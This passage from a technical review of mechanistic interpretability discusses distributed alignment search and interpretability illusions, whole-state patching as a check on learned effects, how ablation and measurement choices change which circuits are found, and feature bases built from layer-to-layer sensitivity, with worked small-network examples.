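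$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The unit $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is causally disconnected. Its output weight is zero, so changing its value would not change the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant. It is zero on every input, so swapping its value between inputs has no effect, but setting it to any other value would change the output.

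Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Now patch along the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions, $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference has a component of $4/\sqrt{2}$ along d, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is

$$0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5,$$

the same as if $h_3$ had taken its source value, although $h_3$ is still 1. The patch gets its signal from $h_1$ and delivers it through $h_2$. Patching either unit alone would have done nothing. DAS judges directions by the output, so it has no reason to prefer $h_3$ to this one.

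Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task in which the model must finish a sentence with "Mary" instead of repeating "John". They trained two directions to carry the order of the names, one in the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had not found to matter for this task, and one in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP's 3,072 hidden units feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the names each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

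| What they patched | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| All the MLP's hidden units | −8 | 0 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, keeping only what the name-mover heads can read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

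The MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, yet copying all of the MLP's activity slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They thought it unlikely that the MLP really holds two signals about name order that cancel out, partly because they could find an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. But they accepted the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model because its effect barely depended on a disconnected part, and because it was close to the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78).

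### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, repeated the experiment and got similar accuracies, so the dispute is over what the results mean. They mainly object that removing a direction's disconnected part can make a legitimate direction fail too. In the three-unit network, only the component of a state along (0, 2, 1) affects the output, so the direction for $h_3$, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the connected part alone moves it only to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the original change.

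The objection is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the same test leaves the supposedly illusory direction with 40 percent of its effect, more than the real direction keeps. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the connected part to length 1, which they expect to make the loss worse. In this network, rescaling removes the loss. Patching along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. But the illusory direction has the same connected part once rescaled, so it also passes. With or without rescaling, the test cannot identify the real pathway here, because the network has only one output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

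Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the MLP direction switched only 4.2 percent of the answers. They point out that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the logit difference without changing any answer. That is true, but the average logit difference in this task is about 3.5, so the learned direction removed roughly 1.6, a substantial amount. Makelov and colleagues note that several parts of a model often share a signal, and three parts with this much influence would switch the answer.

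A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is easier to dismiss. They learned directions that made a larger GPT-2 model answer with one landmark's location when asked about another, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, this supports only a high-level model that returns the source prompt's answer.

Wu and colleagues would call such effects latent causal structure, not illusions, if there were better evidence for them. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden layer of their three-unit network can make the illusory direction look like the real one. Calling $h_2$ dormant assumes that the individual units are the network's parts. Still, the patch makes $h_2$ nonzero, which no input does. The patch's effect shows what the network could compute from an altered state, but an account of how the network handles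 its inputs can omit it.

### Why a part can do more than the whole

The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, at 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?* They compare every learned effect with whole-state patching, an interchange intervention that copies the entire activation vector at the same location. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

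Let Δ = s − b be the change in state between the two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output measure, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. To first order, meaning that one ignores how w changes as the state moves, whole-state patching changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

For any full set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ at right angles to each other,

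$$e(d_1) + \dots + e(d_n) = w\cdot\Delta.$$

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

Suppose that Δ = (1, 1) and w = (2, −1):

| What one patches | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| The first coordinate | 2 |
| The second coordinate | −1 |
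| Along the change itself, (1, 1)/√2 | 1 |
| Along the gradient, (2, −1)/√5 | 1 |
| Along the most effective single direction | about 2.08 |

The first coordinate has twice the effect of the whole because it leaves out the second, which counteracts it. That does not make it a purer version of the variable that changed. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w, and its effect is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big) = \tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{10}\big) \approx 2.08.$$

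If w and Δ are at right angles, patching the whole state has no effect, but this formula still gives a positive number. A direction halfway between them then combines Δ, a change that doesn't affect the output, with w, a direction that affects the output but along which the inputs don't differ, as in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

The network and the inputs fix the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines which effect in that range a learned direction has. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it rewards directions whose effect exceeds that of intervening on the whole representation. A squared error with a particular effect as its target penalises overshooting.

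### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks such as subject–verb agreement and sentiment. They started with the last state before the output. All information from the input passes through this state, so copying all of it has the same total effect, T, as replacing the input. When they trained DAS with cross-entropy, its effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 model–task combinations, with a median between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When they trained it from the same starting directions to minimize the squared error relative to T, its effect typically differed from T by only 3 percent.

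The theory also predicted the size of the largest possible effect. In tasks with two possible answers, all input pairs share nearly the same gradient direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in state, the largest effect of a single direction is

$$\frac{T}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3T. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect to within a median of 2.1 to 5.6 percent in the thirteen models to which the formula applied. One exception to the general excess was the version of the name task with twenty possible names, where no single direction exceeded T in any model, but DAS did once it could use 16 or more dimensions.

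A location inside a network usually carries only part of the total effect T, so the researchers measured the effect of whole-state patching at each location. In the six smallest models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, by a median of 0.14T. DAS trained with squared error to match T also overshot, because T was too high a target for most locations. When the researchers trained it to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same location instead, it came close to that target.

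The excess can occur without training. An untrained direction halfway between the average change and the average gradient had 2.11 times the effect of whole-state patching, summed over locations outside the name task. The excess comes from the choice of direction, and cross-entropy favours directions that have it.

Much of the excess inside the models came from attention. In one test, the answer depended on whether a film review was positive or negative. Copying the whole state at the review's verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of about 0.1T, while the learned direction had an effect of 0.86T. Freezing later attention patterns at their base values reduced the learned direction's effect to 0.09T, because the direction worked mainly by making the last position attend more to the verb. Across all locations, freezing attention removed 58 percent of the excess but only 10 percent of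 the effect of whole-state patching.

DAS had an effect at 4,300 locations where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even counting what each location added to a swap elsewhere in the same layer. The median effect was small, at 0.04T, so the number of locations alone makes the problem look worse than it is.

### CausalGym and the proposed check

These results matter for benchmarks that rank methods by how strongly they change the output, such as CausalGym, which covers 29 linguistic tasks. DAS's published score there is a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped the base and source positions, which affected 19 tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After the researchers corrected the error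 and retrained DAS, it still beat whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at the five model sizes they tested.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS scored higher because it found better locations. They rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and measured whole-state patching where DAS did best. DAS's excess over whole-state patching there was 1.02 to 1.08 times the whole gap in scores, so better locations did not explain its lead. However, whole-state patching did reproduce one of CausalGym's main findings, the route inferred for words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, in the one model where they checked it.

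They propose three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location alone. Then patch the location together with one other region of the layer and subtract that region's own effect, which leaves what the location adds. Keep the larger of the two figures. The researchers choose the other region on training pairs and measure the effect on test pairs.
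2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend always freezing attention. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, so there is little reason to skip it.

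But the check measures only the size of an effect, not its route. In the three-unit network, the real direction, the illusory one and whole-state patching all move the output from 1 to 5, so the illusory direction passes. The reference can also be close to zero at a location that later layers use. For example, with Δ = (1, 1) and w = (1, −1), the two coordinates have effects of 1 and −1, which cancel. The network may still use both coordinates if they vary separately on other inputs. Testing pairs in which only one coordinate changes would reveal this.

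When the high-level model predicts an answer different from the source's, a swap should also be compared with that prediction rather than with whole-state patching. In the equality network, swapping one relation between two inputs that both had the answer "different" produced the answer "same". Copying the whole state would have produced "different" again.

### States that no input produces

As in the equality network, a swap can put a network in a state that no input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that some swap of coordinates between natural states of a class leaves the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero, taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0,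 r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. They also measure shifts away from natural states for DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

An unnatural state is harmless if it differs from a natural one only in ways that later layers ignore. Patching $h_3$ in the three-unit network gives (1, 0, 5), which never occurs but is unnatural only in the value of $h_1$ relative to the others. The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), which activates $h_2$. Both outputs are correct, so whether the divergence matters depends on the claim being made. Either patch supports a claim about what the output layer computes as a whole, but the illusory one is misleading about which unit carries the input.

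Grant and colleagues built a small classifier in which adding the average difference between classes turns B into A. For one of the two B inputs, the patch worked by activating a hidden unit that stays off for every natural input of either class. In an extended version, the same patched state gave A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others, where no input from the original classes would have given C. An experimenter who tested only the contexts that gave A would have missed the problem.

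To keep patched states closer to natural ones, the researchers added a penalty to DAS. It compares each patched state with the average of natural states that have the values the swap should produce. On the Alpaca task, a small penalty brought the states closer without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions trained this way also transferred better to classes absent from training. The researchers acknowledge that a state close to natural ones can still activate an unusual pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that a DAS swap along one direction never moves the state farther than whole-state patching does, so a smaller change doesn't rule out an unusual pathway either.

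### What a learned subspace must pass

A learned subspace should count as a variable that the network uses only if swapping its values between inputs produces the predicted answers on new inputs and in new formats, and does so better than swapping a subspace learned in a random network. Some swaps should call for an answer that neither input gives, since otherwise the subspace might carry only the final answer. If the claim is that the network has already computed a relation, researchers should also try to split the subspace into parts that represent the related things separately, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT.

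The subspace also has to work through a mechanism the network uses without the patch. On pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable, patching the whole state should have an effect in the same direction as patching the subspace. If the subspace patch has a larger effect, the excess should not count as evidence. If the whole-state effect is close to zero, the claim needs support from other inputs on which the supposed opposing signals vary separately. A patch can also produce an effect of the right size through the wrong route, so researchers should check which later parts of the network respond and whether those parts respond the same way to natural inputs.

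By this standard, the MLP direction in GPT-2 has not been shown to be a variable, because copying the whole MLP state had the opposite effect. The evidence for the residual-stream direction is much stronger, because whole-state patching also switched many answers and the name movers read that direction, though the part of its effect above 123.6 percent does not strengthen this evidence. The results for Alpaca's price comparisons generalized well to new limits and formats, but those tests did not compare the learned subspaces with whole-state patching. There is therefore good evidence that Alpaca uses these variables, but the size of their effect remains uncertain.

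## How task, comparison inputs and hypothesis change the features found

To test a part of a network by intervention, researchers have to choose which inputs to run, what value to replace the part's activation with and what to measure in the output. For interchange interventions, they also have to choose a high-level causal model that predicts the result. Changing any one of these choices can reverse the conclusion about the same part. Anyone who defines features by causal role therefore has to specify which choices are right or accept that features depend on them.

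### Four choices that change the verdict

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows how the choice of inputs can change the circuit found. It reports searches of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for small circuits, meaning sets of connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. A circuit that does about as well as the whole model scores near 1. The circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic but 0.04 on choosing between "Mary" and "John", and the circuit found on the name task scored 1.06 on names but 0.15 on arithmetic. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 and 0.84. A researcher who used the mixture would therefore report one circuit for both tasks, while using the tasks separately would give two circuits, each almost useless for the other task.

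The replacement value determines what an ablation removes. A part's activation is its average over some set of inputs plus a deviation specific to the current input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation uses the part's value from another input, which replaces one deviation with another. These methods give different results for each of the three imaginary parts in the table.

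| Values the part takes | What later layers use | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on every input | the value itself | output changes | no change | no change |
| 1 or −1, equally often | its square | output changes | output changes | no change |
| 4 or 6, equally often (here 4) | whether it exceeds 5.5 | no change | no change | output changes, if the new value is 6 |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the first pattern in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses its connection to the input only to get the characters' positions. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the positions intact because they are the same for every input, but essential under zero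 ablation, which removes them. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling, but graded them against the connections needed under zero ablation, and none found the full set. All three found exactly the right set when graded against the connections needed under resampling.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly determines the task. On the name task, zero ablation identifies everything the model needs, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that behavior intact, so it identifies only what the model uses to choose between names.

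Zero is also an arbitrary value to a model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. This matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the damage from zero and mean ablation of units involved in grammar. The two correlated at 0.988 or more in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but only at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often were not. When resampling, researchers often take the new value from a closely matched input, but *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that this value can still reveal useful information about the original input.

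The choice of output measure can change how closely a circuit appears to match the model. Suppose a model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and a circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit appears to recover 100 percent of the model's preference, even though it matches the model on neither prompt. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 300, which average 187.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first when they reported 87 percent for their circuit in GPT-2 Small, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures by taking percentages first.

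The candidate algorithm can mislead in the same way. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and used distributed alignment search to look for variables in each layer. In the first four layers they could locate each number separately, so the model had not started adding. A search for the total also succeeded perfectly in these layers, because copying all three numbers has the same effect on the answer as copying their sum. A researcher who tested only for the total would have wrongly concluded that the network had already computed it.

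Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together on GPT-2 Small's name task, using only settings from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale described each circuit by its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two random combinations gave different descriptions 73 percent of the time. Fixing the output measure lowered this to 59 percent, the largest drop from fixing any one choice. Much of the disagreement was about size, but among circuits of equal size, descriptions of layers alone still differed 27 percent of the time.

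### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether poor search methods could explain such disagreements, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

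The first approach was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit in a circuit. An interpretation counted as valid if each unit's gate followed consistently from the gates of the units feeding it. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

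The second approach was to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. For this example, the researchers tested two of the 56 XOR formulas simple enough for a network of this depth. They tried matching each formula's intermediate gates to every possible group of units and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. They found 159 matches, including some for each formula, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

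A smaller network shows how one unit can be interpreted in several ways. Its first layer computes $h_1 = x_1 + 2x_2$ and $h_2 = 2x_1 + x_2$, its second layer computes $k_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 3)$, and its output is $y = k_1 - 2k_2$.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | k₁ | k₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
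| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 1.5 for both units, $h_1$ stands for $x_2$ and $h_2$ stands for $x_1$, and the second layer computes OR and AND. With cutoffs of 0.5 for $h_1$ and 2.5 for $h_2$, $h_1$ stands for OR and $h_2$ for AND, and the second layer only passes them on. Both readings are consistent on all four inputs, but they place the computation of OR and AND in different layers.

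Méloux and colleagues repeated the counts on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

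Reducing the number of explanations requires a stricter criterion. Every explanation in these counts already meets its criterion perfectly, so a more thorough search could only add more. The repeated counts are too low, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits and never spread one gate over several units when interpreting a circuit.

One way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest, but this often leaves ties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case where a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally. In a network that computes min(1, a + b), for example, the circuit containing only a and the circuit containing only b are such a pair.

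The 159 matches are the better evidence that the causal criterion itself is too weak, because they passed swaps. The test for circuit interpretations involves no swaps, and swaps would reject both readings of the small network above. If $h_1$ stands for $x_2$, copying it from (0, 1) into (0, 0) should give an XOR of 1, and copying it from (1, 0) into (0, 1) should give 0, but y = 2 both times. If $h_1$ stands for OR, copying it from (1, 0) into (0, 0) and from (0, 0) into (0, 1) should give opposite outputs for the two swaps, but y = 1 both times.

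However, some of these matches can be compatible. If one unit copies its value to another, the same variable can pass the test at both units, and both findings are correct. Matches to two algorithms with different intermediate steps are harder to reconcile, unless the network computes both sets of steps.

Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a language model, but repeated searches find different ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and only word frequency varied. The circuits differed between frequency ranges, and also between repeated searches within one range. Yet connections found only for rare words, for example, also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges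 recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that used separate parts for two rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each search finds one of a class of interchangeable circuits.

Mahale disputes this for the name task, where circuits found under different settings agreed barely more often than chance about which examples they got right (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance). But Mahale also varied the ablation and the output measure, and many of the circuits were so small that they were right only about half the time. The largest circuits were right about 95 percent of the time and agreed on 92 percent of examples, so they differed mainly in their rare errors. The results are compatible if word frequency changes only which connections the search selects, while other settings change what the circuits do.

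### Sorting inputs by where a hypothesis holds

A 70 percent success rate for swaps could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right on all inputs, or exactly right on some and wrong on others. Geiger and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by looking for sets of inputs between which every swap succeeded, but a single failed swap was enough to exclude an input. Pîslar and colleagues combine several causal models, each of which covers part of the inputs. They assign the inputs that none of these models explains to a trivial model with no intermediate steps, which always fits but explains nothing. They measure a combination's strength by the share of inputs that the other models cover.

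The test used GPT-2 Small, trained to evaluate 64 short logical expressions. When the required IIA was 1, no single causal model covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75 percent and another 88 percent. When it was 0.8, single models also covered all the inputs. The gain at an IIA of 1 is partly due to extra freedom, because the method assigns inputs to models using the same swaps that determine the score, and counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model.

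Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a test on new inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a location that matches the hypothesised variable at least partly, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answer, and look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs have a link.
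4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They first applied it to GPT-2 Small trained to compute $o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ is true half the time. A search for the final answer $o_5$ found an early location with an IIA of 0.78. Sorting the inputs revealed one group in which $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false and another in which it was true. In the first group, $o_5$ is the same as $o_3$, so a location that holds only $o_3$ can be mistaken for one that holds the answer.

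This explanation also predicts the score. If the location holds only $o_3$, a swap fails only when $o_3$ is false in the source and the two inputs differ on $o_1 \wedge o_2$. The probability of that is

$$\tfrac12 \times \big(2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34\big) = \tfrac{3}{16},$$

which gives an expected IIA of 0.81, close to the 0.78 observed.

Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure for $o_1 \wedge o_2$ and found an earlier location that held only $o_1$. They conclude that the network uses the formula above rather than the equivalent $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$. This is good evidence for the first formula, but the results of Méloux and colleagues are a reason to also search for $o_1 \vee o_3$ before ruling out the second.

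The method also worked on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt listed ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs passed swaps in both directions. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last, but failed for the six in the middle. Selecting new inputs by position alone raised the IIA to 90 percent, and selecting them with a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features raised it to 98 percent. These swaps are a real test because changing the position should change the answer.

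A third result is weaker than its high scores suggest. Li and colleagues examined a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that was trained to hold the language spoken in a city, and its IIA was 14.3 percent. Sorting produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, and the IIA within each was about 98 percent. But copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score highly. The researchers conclude from the result that the subspace does not represent language in general.

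### Equivalent explanations and explicit conditions

One response to non-uniqueness is to compare interpretations instead of individual circuits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Many different circuits can then belong to the same interpretation.

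One method estimates whether two models share an interpretation by first making variants of each model, changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then measures how similar two networks are by testing how well a linear map turns one's activations into the other's. Two models score 0 if each always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other model, and 1 if the other model is the closer match half the time.

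Sun and Toneva checked this on six hand-built methods for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sort the list and two count. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups. On the name task, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

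The method can show whether two models share an interpretation without anyone knowing what that interpretation is. But it needs a circuit to start from, so the choices that produced the circuit still affect the result. Whether two networks count as equivalent also depends on how detailed the description is, ranging from inputs and outputs alone, which puts every correct network in one class, to a complete list of weights, which puts each network in its own. The permitted alignment maps also matter, because without limits on them any algorithm can be mapped onto any network.

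Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, would keep the individual findings but have each claim specify the quantity measured, the interventions it covers, and the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. Researchers reporting an ablation would then state how much a given replacement changes a given measure on certain prompts, instead of calling the part "the mechanism". They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", so the figure reflects wording more than the number of wrong findings.

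They also point out that how unique an explanation needs to be depends on its use. Steering may only require the right subspace, while editing a particular fact requires separating individual features. Having several explanations is therefore a problem only when they differ on something the researcher needs to know. The 85 XOR circuits all give the right outputs, but they differ on which units one could safely delete.

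*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) offers a third reply, which rejects the idea of one true decomposition and recommends judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task does not guarantee success elsewhere, and that to predict when a method will fail, researchers need to know which alternatives they have ruled out. That is a good reason to test an explanation on new inputs, but it does not require the explanation to be the only one.

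### Whether a feature relative to a task is subjective

A feature can depend on the task without being merely a matter of the researcher's opinion. Functions in ordinary machines also depend on the system one studies. A car's coolant carries heat away from the engine, and in winter it also warms the cabin. Someone studying the engine would call it a way of losing heat, and someone studying the heater would call it a source of heat. If the coolant leaks, the cabin gets cold regardless of what either of them thinks.

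Features can be relative in the same harmless way. How often $k_3$ matters in the equality network depends on whether we measure the answer or the output number, but anyone who makes the same choice gets the same count. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. The filings differ even if nobody has the magnet needed to tell them apart.

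The comparison supports claims such as "this variable passes these swaps on these inputs", but when two algorithms pass the same tests, it doesn't justify calling either one *the* algorithm. Once the task, replacement value and measure are fixed, choosing between the two algorithms depends on the researcher's preferences or on evidence that nobody has collected yet.

It also does not justify choosing the task after seeing the results. An engineer who counts only the trips on which a heater worked has not shown that it works properly. Sorting inputs carries the same risk, since almost any hypothesis holds on some of them. The boundary in Gemma is credible because position predicts it for new prompts and swaps on its favourable side still change the answer.

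## Bases built from downstream sensitivity, from 2024

Interchange interventions need a high-level causal model, and a network may fit several such models equally well. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to define features without such a model. They chose directions in each layer by how strongly each one affects the next layer, so that the features would depend on the network's weights.

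A gradient is the rate at which a number in a later layer changes as the activations move in a given direction. A Jacobian is the table of these rates between two layers, with a row for each number in the later layer and a column for each number in the earlier one. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of this table finds the direction in the earlier layer along which a small step has the largest effect on the later layer, then the direction at right angles to it with the next largest effect, and so on. Each direction's singular value is the size of its effect.

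### From variance to effect

The method starts at the output, where it uses the principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It then moves back one layer at a time and repeats these steps:

1. Collect the layer's activations on many inputs, subtract their average and find the principal components. Drop any direction with almost no variance.
2. Rescale the remaining directions so that each has a variance of 1.
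3. On every input, compute the Jacobian J(x) from these directions to the features already found in the next layer, and stack the Jacobians into one tall table.
4. Take the SVD of that table and rotate the axes to its singular vectors.
5. Drop the directions with singular values near zero, and multiply each of the others by its singular value.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to finding the eigenvectors of

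$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x),$$

where n is the number of inputs. For a direction v of length 1, $v^{\top} M v$ is the next layer's squared response to a small step along v, averaged over the data.

In the first hidden layer of the equality network, with all 16 inputs equally likely, the principal components are easy to find:

| Direction in (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | What it carries | Variance | Effect on the next layer |
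|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | order of x₁ and x₂ | 1/4 | none |
| (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | order of x₃ and x₄ | 1/4 | none |
| (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | p, whether x₁ and x₂ differ | 1/8 | some |
| (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 | q, whether x₃ and x₄ differ | 1/8 | some |

Step 5 drops the two order directions because the next layer doesn't use the order of the inputs, so their singular values are zero. Ranking by variance would put these directions first, since they account for two thirds of the total variance.

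The second hidden layer ends up with a single feature. Since $k_1 - k_2$ and $k_3 - k_4$ both equal $p - q$ on every input, the activations never vary along $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, and step 1 drops that direction. The output depends only on $s = k_1 + k_2 - 0.99k_3 - 0.99k_4$, the input to the last ReLU.

Only the two-dimensional space of p and q remains in the first hidden layer. The network treats the two pairs of inputs alike, so by symmetry the SVD picks p + q and p − q as the axes. Neither axis represents whether one particular pair is equal. The method therefore finds the information that later layers use, but not the variables of the equality algorithm, which passed every swap at this layer.

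### Weights that can change without changing behaviour

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue for this procedure in a companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, which they call degeneracy. If a description of the network changes when the weights change but the function does not, part of the description is unrelated to the computation.

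The equality network has this problem. Because its activations never vary along (1, −1, −1, 1), adding that vector to $W_3$ doesn't change any output. The weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 become 2, 0, −1.99 and 0.01. In the new network $k_2$ has a weight of zero, so testing that unit would suggest it is unused, although changing $k_2$ in the original network could change the answer. The Local Interaction Basis gives the same feature s for both networks.

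More generally, let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from unit j, with activation $a_j$, to unit i in the next layer, and let $u_i$ be the sum that unit i receives. Then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i}\,a_j.$$

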